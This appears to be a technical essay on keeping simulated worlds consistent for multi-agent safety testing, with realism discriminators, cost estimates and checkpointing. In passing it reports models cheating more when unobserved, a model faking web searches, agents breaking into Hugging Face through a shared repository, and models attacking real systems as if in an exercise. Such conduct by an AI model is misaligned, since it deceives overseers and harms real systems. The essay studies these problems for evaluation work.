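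Slack makes dead ends less likely. If no meeting overlaps with more than five others, one of six rooms is always free for the next meeting, whatever order the agents ask in. (The 45 rooms in the proof are needed to get the right probabilities without memory.) A stuck simulator can sometimes recover by inventing an event, such as a price change last night, but the event has to fit what every agent in the scope has seen.

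Some facts are easy to generate in one order and practically impossible to generate in the other. An agent might see a file's cryptographic checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, before anybody opens the file. The simulator should write the file before showing the checksum, because otherwise it would later have to write a plausible file with exactly that code. Goldreich and colleagues prove that no efficient program can imitate certain objects, using functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

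A tester can at least measure how often dead ends occur. Bellare and Rogaway prove in *The Security of Triple Encryption and a Framework for Code-Based Game-Playing Proofs* that if two programs behave identically until some bad event, an observer's chance of telling them apart is at most the probability of that event. If a simulator reaches a dead end in 1% of runs and otherwise behaves exactly like a fully generated world, the rate at which agents reach any given verdict can differ between the two by at most one percentage point. A language model that makes up prices won't exactly meet the condition of otherwise identical behavior. The result also compares two simulations, so it can't show that either resembles a real company.

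### Searches and forgotten channels

The result of a search depends on every record. If the buying agent searches the 2,000-line price list for items under $10, the simulator could generate the whole list, but it would lose the benefit of generating only the lines that agents read. It could instead decide on the result, say seven items, and record the condition that every other unread line costs at least $10. An empty result requires a similar condition. After a few dozen searches, each new price has to satisfy a long list of these conditions, and it becomes more likely that no price can satisfy them all.

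Searches are difficult even in the mathematical setting. One open problem that Goldreich and colleagues listed was how to find the first long run of ones in a stretch of a huge random sequence. For short runs, they suggest putting at least one run in every block of a certain size, so that the program never has to look far. A random sequence would almost always have a short run in each block anyway. A builder could likewise put at least one cheap item on every page of a price list, if pages of real lists usually have one.

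The tester may also choose the wrong scope. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to work alone, but they communicated through a shared software repository. If two groups have seen incompatible facts before they meet, the simulator can't reconcile them. When in doubt, the tester should choose the wider scope. This adds some constraints, but looking up an existing fact usually takes less work than generating a new one. For facts about the outside world, such as a carrier's address, separate simulators can use the same random source, like the copies that Biswas and colleagues describe. Groups that meet unexpectedly will then at least agree on those facts.

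### On demand or in advance?

*MIRAGE* (2026) imitates the services that a piece of software depends on. It generates facts on demand and, like *OccuBench*, keeps them only in a language model's context. This can be enough for a short scenario, but no program checks what the earlier answers imply.

*The Era by Eon Benchmark* generates a whole company from random seeds before the test and calculates the correct answers from the finished records. An automatic check rebuilds the data from the seeds and compares every byte with the original. The builders can add another day of changes and recalculate the answers, which lets them test whether an agent relies on outdated information.

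*EvolveScaler* (2026) creates long records of changing information by having a language model write a program that generates the events and the answers. If the model wrote the record directly, one small inconsistency could spread through later updates. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) combines the two approaches for simulated websites. It recommends verifying each site before use, then updating it only when an event requires a change. This recommendation is based partly on a study of 500 unchecked sites with 6,842 tasks.

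Generating facts in advance is better for comparing models, because every model then faces the same world. Facts generated on demand can depend on the order of the questions. They can also depend on why an agent is asking, since a language model may invent a cheap supplier if the request shows that the agent is looking for one. In Dong and Mani's definition, the hidden solution depends only on the rules and the random bits, so the questions can't change it. A builder who generates facts on demand can get closer to this by having software draw the price before the language model receives the request.

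On-demand generation suits long, open-ended tests in which agents might ask about almost anything but will look at very little. Most shared worlds probably need some details written in advance and others generated on demand. Memphis's facts file, for instance, fixes many details before a trial, but no file can cover every question. In the trading company, the price list, ledger and past orders should exist before the first tool call because agents will search them and add them up, but the name of the carrier's driver can be generated when someone asks for it.

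## How can a shared world be compared with deployment?

A tester can show a language model one record from the simulated world and one from deployment, and ask which is real. If the model can only guess, the simulation has passed, at least for that model. Researchers have run this test on the records of single agents, and in the best case the model did no better than chance. None of the studies below ran it on a group of agents that share a world, and a simulation can fail for the group even if it passes for each agent separately.

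### How the discriminator test works

A discriminator is a model that has to tell simulated records from real ones. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) pair each simulated record with many real ones and count how often the discriminator picks the simulated one as real. They call this share the realism win rate. At 10%, the discriminator is right nine times out of ten, and at 50% it does no better than chance.

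The best score that any discriminator could reach depends on how much the two worlds differ. Let P(x) be the probability of a record x in deployment and Q(x) its probability in the simulation. The total variation distance between the two worlds is:

TV = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The total variation distance (TV) between the simulated world and deployment is 0 if both produce every record equally often, and 1 if no record could come from both. Let P(x) be the probability of record x in deployment and Q(x) its probability in the simulation. Suppose a discriminator is given one record at a time, and half of the records are simulated. Its best rule is to answer "simulated" whenever Q(x) is larger than P(x). This rule is right with probability ½ × Σ max(P(x), Q(x)). The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them, so this probability equals (1 + TV)/2.

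In an earlier example, two stock lookups disagreed 20% of the time in the simulation and 2% of the time in real companies. If the worlds differ in nothing else, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.18, and a discriminator that sees one record at a time can reach at most 59% accuracy. A discriminator that sees a real and a simulated record side by side can do at least as well, because it can ignore one of them. For a TV of 0.18, its best accuracy is between 59% and about 66%.

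The formula gives only a minimum for the total variation (TV) distance. If a discriminator is right 59% of the time on single records, the TV distance must be at least 0.18. If it is right 50% of the time, the worlds could be identical, or the discriminator could be failing to detect a difference.

### Why every agent can pass and the group still fail

Suppose the trading company's supplier is equally likely to use any of ten carriers, and the buying and warehouse agents both ask which one is bringing their goods. In deployment, both agents get the same name. In a simulation with a separate model session for each agent, each session picks a carrier independently, so the two names match only one time in ten.

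Each agent's record, taken alone, has the same distribution as in deployment, so its TV is 0 and no discriminator can exceed 50% accuracy. A discriminator that sees both records can check whether the names match. The names always match in deployment, but only 10% of the time in the simulation. The TV between the joint records is 0.9, and the best possible accuracy is 95%.

The distance between joint records from simulation and deployment is at least as large as the distance between any single agent's records, because a discriminator that has every agent's records can use just one agent's. The joint records therefore reveal the simulation whenever one agent's records do, and may reveal it even when no single agent's records do.

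Even a single conversation can look unrealistic as a whole when its individual messages look realistic. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, gave a simulator a tool for writing more realistic user messages. The individual messages improved, but a discriminator recognised the full conversations as simulated just as easily as before, apparently because the scenarios were harmful and the conversations developed unnaturally.

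### OpenAI's tool simulator

The win rate closest to 50% comes from OpenAI's replay, described earlier, of about 120,000 coding sessions in which its employees had used GPT-5.4. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues kept everything before the final turn of each session and had the newer GPT-5.5 write that turn again, while GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. The simulator could use the original session, the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only services.

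If the simulator has the original session, it can return the same result when GPT-5.5 makes the same tool call as the old model. It can also reproduce failures, such as a service that was down, which matters because unexpected failures often lead to misbehaviour. The original session helps less when the new model makes different calls. The simulator can also run commands in its copy of the code, including files not yet under version control, and return the actual output.

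A discriminator based on GPT-5.4 then received the shared beginning of a session and two endings in random order, one real and one simulated. It picked the simulated ending as the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four. Each aid that the researchers tested seemed to help on its own, and combining them helped more.

This is good evidence that a simulator with real code and real records does far better than one that makes everything up, but weaker evidence that nobody could tell the difference between simulation and deployment. GPT-5.4 wrote the real endings and GPT-5.5 the simulated ones, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 misbehaved more in most categories. The endings therefore differed for reasons unrelated to the tools, and the discriminator apparently couldn't use those differences either. Williams and colleagues also had agents improve the prompts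 of the simulator and the discriminator in turn, over eight rounds, so the simulator had been partly tuned against the model that graded it.

A shared world would lose some of these advantages because a new scenario has no original session to copy from. Past responses could even cause contradictions if the simulator used different days' responses for different agents. For example, the buying agent might get Monday's genuine stock count and the warehouse agent Tuesday's, and the two would conflict.

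### Which settings the detection rates cover

The rates at which GPT-5.2 recognised tests, mentioned earlier, come from a different experiment by Williams and colleagues. GPT-5.2 produced all the records, and a separate call to GPT-5.2 classified each one on its own:

| Records | Setting | Classified as an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Real deployment | ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% |
| Simulated deployment | ChatGPT conversations with the last response written again | 5.12% |
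| Traditional tests | Maths and research questions, coding tasks, alignment tests | 98.9–100% |

The ChatGPT data left out Codex, business customers and OpenAI's own employees, so the 5.12% covers only simulated chat, not the coding sessions with simulated tools.

These verdicts would correctly tell simulated chats from real ones 49.9% of the time, compared with about 97% for telling traditional tests from real chats. But the classifier relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions, which real users' messages rarely contain. It could easily miss a subtler fault in the simulated environment.

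Williams and colleagues simulated the release of GPT-5.4 and predicted that the model would misuse its web browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had run a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times as high. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

### Audits with Petri

OpenAI started from real sessions, whereas Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, usually has a model invent the scenario. This model, called the auditor, also plays the user and makes up the tool responses. A second model works in the scenario and isn't told that the auditor is making it up.

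Kissane and colleagues ran 50 audits in which a coding agent faced a test that no honest fix could pass. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the audits with real coding sessions, it judged the audit more realistic only 4.6% of the time. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised that to 32.8%.

In one scenario, the discriminator's reasoning described the richer audits as "too clean" much less often, but mentioned inconsistent tool results slightly more often. Kissane and colleagues think the auditor had trouble keeping track of a more complicated environment. With several agents, the auditor would have even more to track, so adding realistic detail without a world-state store could make the simulation easier to recognise.

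In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used more computing power for each of the auditor's actions. The auditor drafts several versions of an action, a copy of the model under test criticises them, and the version the copy finds most like deployment goes into the audit. The win rate was 28% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both the model under test and the discriminator. It was 18% when the researchers instead used a similar amount of computing power to run longer audits with several branches and picked the most realistic branch.

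More capable models were harder to fool. On a larger set of scenarios, the method raised the win rate from 10% to 26% with Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 7% with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% with GPT-5.5. In coding scenarios, running the agent inside real coding software such as Claude Code also raised Sonnet 4.6's rate from 9% to 21%.

With the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, an earlier version of the method raised the win rate from 66% to 83%. That is no better than 17%, because Haiku's answers would be right 83% of the time if they were reversed, so it could evidently tell the two kinds of record apart. A tester should aim for 50% and treat a rate well above that as a sign of a difference too.

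More realism can also change what a test measures. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that their audits departed further from the planned scenario, especially with GPT-5.5. Anthropic reports that its changes to Petri made planted opportunities for misbehaviour appear later and among more ordinary material, so some models missed them. If the trading company's tester hides a forged invoice among 500 genuine ones, the accounts agent may never open it.

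### Cues in the task and cues in the environment

A discriminator may recognise a test by what happens in it. If a stranger offers the accounts agent a bribe in its first hour, the day will look abnormal even if the stock figures are consistent. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate such cues in the task from cues in the environment.

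Researchers collected real coding sessions by AISI's staff, had a model summarise the tasks, and ran the same tasks again in the institute's simulated environment. Since the tasks are the same, if a discriminator can tell the reruns from the originals, the environment must be the reason. The researchers then compared the real sessions with simulated tests of whether a model would sabotage safety research, where both the task and the environment differ.

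Most models did worse than chance on the reruns, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. All the models recognised the sabotage tests more easily, and often gave the high stakes as their reason. Better simulation can't remove that cue, but Souly and colleagues point out that the cue may do little harm if deployment contains the same kind of task, because the agents would be just as suspicious there.

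Ahlqvist and colleagues used the method with newer models. They restarted 50 real coding sessions from the user's opening message and compared the results with the originals. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the win rate stayed below 20% when either of their two techniques was used alone. The simulators differed, so this doesn't prove that newer models are better at spotting the same faults, but these environments were still recognisable as simulations.

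For the trading company, a tester could take a real company's orders, invoices and deliveries from an ordinary day, run them in the simulation, and compare the two sets of records. If a discriminator can distinguish the simulated records from the real ones, the environment needs improvement. But if it can do so only when the simulation includes the bribe, then the bribe is what reveals the simulation, and making the records more consistent won't help.

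### A test for groups

The missing experiment needs a real company whose buying, accounts and warehouse agents already work together and log everything they see. The simulated company should use the same models and the same tasks, so that the discriminator can't go by the agents' style or the kind of work. The tester then gives it more and more access:

| What the discriminator gets | What it can find |
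|---|---|
| One agent's view of the day | Odd details in that view, such as a supplier who always answers within a minute |
| All three views, in order of time | Contradictions between views, such as two stock counts for the same minute |
| All three views, and leave to ask questions of the world | Faults that no agent happened to run into, such as a new record that disappears |

The discriminator might probe a world by searching the mail, adding up the ledger, or saving a note from one account and looking for it from another. It mustn't do this in a working company, but the tester can restore a backup of the real company's systems on separate machines and let the discriminator probe that copy. A backup doesn't contain any people, so the discriminator can't question suppliers or customers, and the simulated outsiders should stay silent too.

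A discriminator may do better with all three views because they give it more weak cues to add up, even if the views don't contradict each other. To check, the tester can have it score each view separately, combine the scores, and compare the accuracy of the combined score with its accuracy when it reads the views together. If it is more accurate reading them together, it has probably detected something about how the views fit together.

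The discriminator itself needs testing as well:

- **Compare real days with other real days.** Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, had an auditor take over real coding sessions partway through, for at most three exchanges. The resulting records won 42% of comparisons with other real sessions. This would look like a small failure, but the untouched originals won only 43%. Audits built from scratch won 29%.
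- **Plant a fault.** The tester can take a real day and change one stock count in the warehouse agent's view. If the discriminator overlooks this, it isn't checking the views against each other, and its failure to recognise the simulated company means little.
- **Show each pair in both orders.** Menon, in *Measuring eval awareness the realism win rate is fragile*, found that simulated records won more often when they came second. The difference was 30 to 43 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 7 to 9 with Claude Opus 4.5.

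### How many records the test needs

Suppose the tester wants to know whether a discriminator is right 55% of the time or only guessing. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of independent pairs is:

n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 783

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.842 from the 80% chance. About 30 pairs are enough to detect a discriminator that is right 75% of the time, so a small test can find large faults. Comparing two measured accuracies, such as 50% with one view and 55% with all three, takes about 1,565 pairs per accuracy if each is measured on a separate sample.

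Several pairs from the same day provide less information than the same number from different days. In Lim and Neo's study, 92% of the variation in win rates was between the original sessions, so they based their margin of error on the 10 sessions rather than the 90 audits. If a tester takes ten pairs from each day of the trading company, and results from the same day have a correlation of 0.5, the tester needs about 4,300 pairs, from 431 days, instead of 783. Reusing a few real days in hundreds of pairs causes the same problem.

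A discriminator is also a poor way to look for rare contradictions. If a contradiction occurs in 1% of simulated days and never in real ones, and the worlds are otherwise identical, a discriminator judging single days can be at most 50.5% accurate. Distinguishing that accuracy from guessing would take more than 78,000 days. A history checker that looks for the contradiction directly has a 95% chance of finding at least one in 300 simulated days.

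### Limits of the test

A better discriminator may succeed where another fails. Menon showed the same records to two models. The simulated records won 28% to 45% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 as the discriminator, but only 4.4% to 7% with Opus 4.5. When the models rated each record on its own, every simulated record had a lower average score than every real one, which would correspond to a win rate of zero. A simulation can also go out of date because newer models are better at spotting faults.

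Tuning a simulator against a discriminator can hide faults from that discriminator without removing them. For example, if the discriminator flags mismatched stock counts but passes them when a message mentions a delayed update, the simulator may learn to add such messages instead of correcting the counts. Agents who look for the update in the logs would still discover the fault. In the main experiments by Ahlqvist and colleagues, copies of one model criticised the auditor's drafts, chose among them and judged the finished audit, so part of the gain may reflect what that model rates as realistic. However, other models that read the transcripts also found fewer signs that the agents suspected a test. Testers should hold back some real records and a discriminator from a different model family until the tuning is over.

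Short records make a simulation look more realistic than it is. OpenAI replaced only the final turn of each session, while agents in a shared world may work for months. If a discriminator correctly labels a single day as simulated or real 55% of the time, and its errors on different days are independent, a majority vote over 101 days will be correct about 84% of the time.

Real records of several agents working together are scarce. OpenAI's sessions are private, and the public collection that Lim and Neo used contains single coding sessions. To share a group's records, a company would have to release every agent's log for the same days, along with mail from customers and suppliers who never agreed to this. If nobody has deployed such a group yet, no such records exist. A company that has deployed one could use a simulation to continue from a real day's work, as Lim and Neo did with coding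 sessions. It would have to capture all the agents, the shared records and any undelivered messages at the same moment, or the simulation would start in an inconsistent state.

Such a company can also directly compare how agents behave in the simulation and in deployment, since behaviour is what the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4, the model that had produced the real coding sessions, in their tool simulator, and it misbehaved about as often as it had in those sessions. The trading company could likewise run its current agents in the simulated company and count how often they overspend, report shortages or accuse each other of lying. If these rates differ from the real ones, as Hsu and Arnesen found for single agents in safety tests, the simulation is a poor guide to deployment, even if no discriminator can distinguish it from the real company.

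## What does consistency cost, and when is it worth paying?

For a small group of agents, consistency mostly takes people's time. A cheap model can write and check every reply in the three-agent trading company for a few dollars a day, but somebody has to build the world-state store and audit the runs. With 30 agents, waiting and spoiled runs waste much more time and money.

### An estimate for 3 and 30 agents

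Suppose the trading company runs for one simulated working day, first with 3 agents and then with 30. The estimate below rests on these assumptions:

- Each agent makes 200 tool calls. For comparison, a trial of Memphis, which has one agent, took 137 to 255 calls to its world model.
- A language model writes every reply. It reads 10,000 tokens and produces 1,000, including its reasoning. A second call of the same size checks the reply. No tokens get the discount for repeated input.
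- An agent thinks for two minutes between receiving a reply and making its next request. One renderer serves everyone and takes 20 seconds per request, including the check.
- Each call and its reply add 1,000 tokens to the agent's view.
- A human auditor earns $50 an hour and needs an hour to read one agent's day.

The token counts are within the range of published figures. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents that help with everyday tasks, used about 5,000 input and 2,500 output tokens per turn. *AlphaLab* (2026), in which several agents run research experiments together, used 29,000 to 47,000 input tokens per call, but its output was only 1–2% of input.

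The estimate uses GPT-5.6 Luna as the cheap renderer and GPT-5.5 as the expensive one. Luna costs $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, according to *E2SIM* (2026), a study that simulates people's everyday lives. GPT-5.5 costs $5 and $30, according to *TraceBench* (2026), a test of how well agents find the causes of changes in data.

| | 3 agents | 30 agents |
|---|---|---|
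| Tool calls | 600 | 6,000 |
| Writing and checking replies, GPT-5.6 Luna | $3.84 | $38.40 |
| Writing and checking replies, GPT-5.5 | $96 | $960 |
| Human audit | $150 | $1,500 |
| Pairs of views | 3 | 435 |
| Luna compares every pair of views | $0.49 | $70 |
| Luna compares each view with the store | $0.15 | $1.54 |
| Average time for a reply | 26 seconds | 8 minutes |
| Real time for the whole day | 8 hours | 33 hours |

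The agents' own model calls are an additional cost. *AlphaLab*'s campaigns cost about $120 to $200 for 2,500 to 4,200 calls, or 3 to 8 cents per call. At that rate, three agents would cost $17 to $48 a day. Luna would add roughly 8% to 22% to that cost, while GPT-5.5 would cost two to six times as much as the agents.

If coded functions answer nine out of ten requests, the bill for writing and checking replies falls by 90%. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu and colleagues report saving over 90% with their own way of simulating environments. Automatic checks can also be cheap. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests agents by replaying recorded world events, spent less than $50 on over 10,000 queries that matched the agents' answers to real outcomes.

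The estimate leaves out building the world, which can easily cost more than running it. Ahmed and Khalil went through 18 rounds of trials and repairs before they accepted a version of Memphis.

### Comparing views

Going from 3 agents to 30 raises the number of pairs from 3 to 435. Comparing two views takes 400,000 input tokens, and Luna's input price doubles for requests above 272,000 tokens. Comparing each view with the store is much cheaper. The table is based on an assumed 250,000 tokens per agent for this, with 200,000 for the view and 50,000 for the matching records.

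Comparing agents' views in pairs can also miss contradictions that appear only when three views are compared together. Suppose three agents each read that the company has reserved 40 of its 100 units for their own customer. Any two of these statements are compatible, but all three would require 120 units.

*If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?*, an essay on the limits of testing, points out that the number of possible contradictions also grows faster than the number of facts. Forty facts form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, while eighty form 3,160 pairs and 82,160 groups of three. A store keeps this manageable because software can calculate many of the facts from a few records. For example, if it calculates the balance from the ledger, nobody has to compare the balance with every past payment.

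### Waiting in line

With three agents, a request waits about 6 seconds on average before rendering starts, if thinking and rendering times vary randomly around their averages. With 30 agents, the renderer is always busy and takes 600 seconds to answer all 30 once. Each agent spends 120 of those seconds thinking, so it waits an average of 480 seconds for a reply.

The simulated clock can hide this wait from the agents, but the tester still waits 33 hours for one simulated working day. If coded functions answer nine out of ten requests immediately, the renderer's replies take under 40 seconds on average, even with 30 agents.

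Putting writes in order also costs time when the agents themselves have to wait, although methods such as CoAgent recover some of it.

### Repeating spoiled runs

Suppose each tool call has a 0.1% chance of a fault serious enough to spoil the run. With 600 calls, 45% of runs will contain at least one such fault, and the tester needs 1.8 attempts on average to get a clean run. With 6,000 calls, 99.8% of runs will be spoiled, and a clean one takes about 400 attempts. To get the same share of clean runs with ten times as many agents, the tester must cut the fault rate to a tenth.

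Saving the world's state regularly makes large runs feasible. If the tester saves it every simulated hour and finds each fault before the next save, they have to repeat only that hour. The 30 agents make 750 calls an hour, so each hour takes about 2.1 attempts. An eight-hour day therefore requires about 17 hours of simulation instead of hundreds of days.

Saving state can be fast. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves an agent's files and running programs together with its position in a log of changes to outside services. The system stores only what has changed since the last save, and does much of the work while the language model is generating output. Saving and restoring added 1% to 3% to completion time on administration and database tasks. Making full copies added 20% on one set of tasks and 59% on another.

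These measurements come from single agents. Guo and colleagues guarantee a consistent result only if nobody else changes the data that the agent uses, an assumption that fails when several agents share a world. To undo a change in an outside database, the system restores the old values of the affected rows. Suppose the buying agent records a delivery, raising the stock from 100 to 150, and the warehouse agent then ships 20 units, leaving 130. Undoing the buying agent's change would set the stock back to 100 and erase the shipment from the count.

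A tester who owns all the servers can avoid this by saving and restoring the whole company at once. Before saving, though, the system has to block new tool calls and wait for running ones to finish. In the example with 30 agents and one busy renderer, about 24 requests would be waiting or in progress at any time, and finishing them would take about eight minutes.

The tester must also restore the agents' contexts, because an agent that remembers the discarded hour could tell its colleagues about sales that never happened. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, let an agent remember its failed attempts so that it can learn from them.

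Discarding spoiled runs can also bias the results. Agents that investigate more will probably encounter more faults, so the remaining runs would make the group look less curious than it is.

### When less consistency is enough

A tester doesn't always have to hide the test. To find out whether three agents can divide a budget, for instance, the tester can tell them that the company is simulated, since Hsu and Arnesen found that merely mentioning an evaluation made no significant difference. The tester then doesn't have to invent five years of old emails to make the company seem real. Stock figures and balances still have to match, because the agents can't divide a budget sensibly if they see different numbers.

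Tests of honesty or obedience are riskier to announce. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the benchmark measures agent behaviour. With the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment with one task, and the added line also hinted at the test's purpose, which Hsu and Arnesen found to matter. Still, newer models may respond more strongly to such announcements.

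Testers can also save money by leaving in the faults that deployed systems have, such as a slow search index.

### Continuing a real session

A tester can also start from a recorded session instead of building a world. Lim and Neo did this in their continuation audits, using 100 sessions from a public collection of work by coding agents. For each session, a language model chose a natural break at the end of a turn. Another model, the auditor, read everything up to the break and continued the session by writing the user's messages and the results of tool calls, while the model under test acted as the agent. A discriminator rated the continued sessions almost as realistic as untouched ones.

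In 900 of these audits, the model never stated that it was being evaluated, though it seemed unsure in five. The same check flagged one of 100 untouched sessions. In one of the unsure cases, the model remarked that an identifier looked fake. The auditor had to make up such details because it had no access to the project's full code.

When the simulated user only asked questions, the three models also differed in how often they edited files without being asked, from 6% to 31% of audits. In other scenarios, some agents never encountered the opportunity to misbehave that the researchers had planned. The models under test also inherited histories that other models had written. They might have noticed this, but Lim and Neo didn't measure whether they did.

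Continuing the work of a group is harder for several reasons:

- A session with one agent has a natural break whenever the agent finishes its turn. If each agent is idle 20% of the time, independently of the others, three agents are all idle for about four minutes of an eight-hour day. Thirty agents almost never are. The tester would have to save half-finished work too.
- The auditor has to invent results for several agents at once and keep them consistent, so the tester needs a store after all. Loading the real company's records into it would reduce the amount of invention.
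- Lim and Neo's audits lasted at most three exchanges. A group may need more than that just to pass a question from the buying agent to the warehouse agent and return an answer.
- The outside world has moved on since the recording. If the agents continue Monday's work on Thursday, the carrier's live tracking page may show that Monday's parcel has already arrived. *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* gives a similar example, in which an AI helps with a grant proposal and then finds the email confirming that somebody has submitted it.

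### Making deployment look like a test

Brazilek and Ornament (2026), in *Plan B for Alignment*, propose making deployment resemble a safety test. They worry about a model that behaves well by default and would act on harmful goals only if it were sure its surroundings were real. If real workplaces contained some of the oddities of tests, the model would have more reason to doubt that they were real. Testers could then tolerate more faults in their simulations.

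In the earlier trading company example, two stock lookups disagreed 20% of the time in the simulation and 2% of the time in real companies. Changing deployment to hide this difference would force a working business to accept conflicting figures in one of every five comparisons, so fixing the simulation is almost certainly better.

*If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* raises further objections. Companies can't safely add errors to information that matters for the work, so a model could look for contradictions there and ignore the rest. Builders can imitate only the flaws they know about, and the model needs to find just one they missed. The model may also need only a very high probability, not certainty, that its surroundings are real.

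Doubt about whether a situation is real could also make some models behave worse. According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, models that detect a test may comply more readily with harmful requests if there seem to be no real consequences. In the incidents Anthropic investigated, models attacked real systems while treating them as part of an exercise. Adding signs of a test to deployment could make this mistake more common, which seems a stronger objection than the cost.

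### Choosing how much to pay for

The facts that have to agree depend on what the test is for and how freely the agents can communicate, including through a shared file.

| Purpose | Agents can't communicate | Agents can communicate |
|---|---|---|
| Measure an ability, such as sharing a budget | Announce the simulation and code the totals that affect the score | Also store every fact that agents might tell each other |
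| Study conduct, such as honesty | Make each view realistic by itself and keep shared totals in a store | Use one store for everything and check all views together |
| Estimate how often something happens in deployment | Continue or replay real sessions | Continue a recorded day of the whole group, or use real software if no such record exists |

Continued or replayed sessions are less useful for finding rare dangers. OpenAI considers traditional targeted tests better for severe but rare behaviour, because replayed conversations mainly show risks that are reasonably common in current use. A targeted test can be short, so there are fewer facts to keep consistent.

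Longer runs and more agents require a more reliable store. A tester can estimate the number of serious faults in a run by multiplying the expected number of tool calls by the measured rate of serious faults per call. If the result is about 0.1, about one run in ten will fail, and restarting the failed runs adds little work. If it is 1 or more, most runs will fail, so the tester should save the state regularly or reduce the fault rate before starting.

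Suppose 80 hours of work at $50 an hour, or $4,000, would reduce the rate of serious faults from 0.1% to 0.01% per call. With three agents, a run costs about $200, including the audit, and the improvement avoids about 0.76 faulty runs for every clean one. The work then pays for itself after about 26 clean runs. With 30 agents and a cost of about $2,000 per run, it pays for itself before the first clean run is finished.
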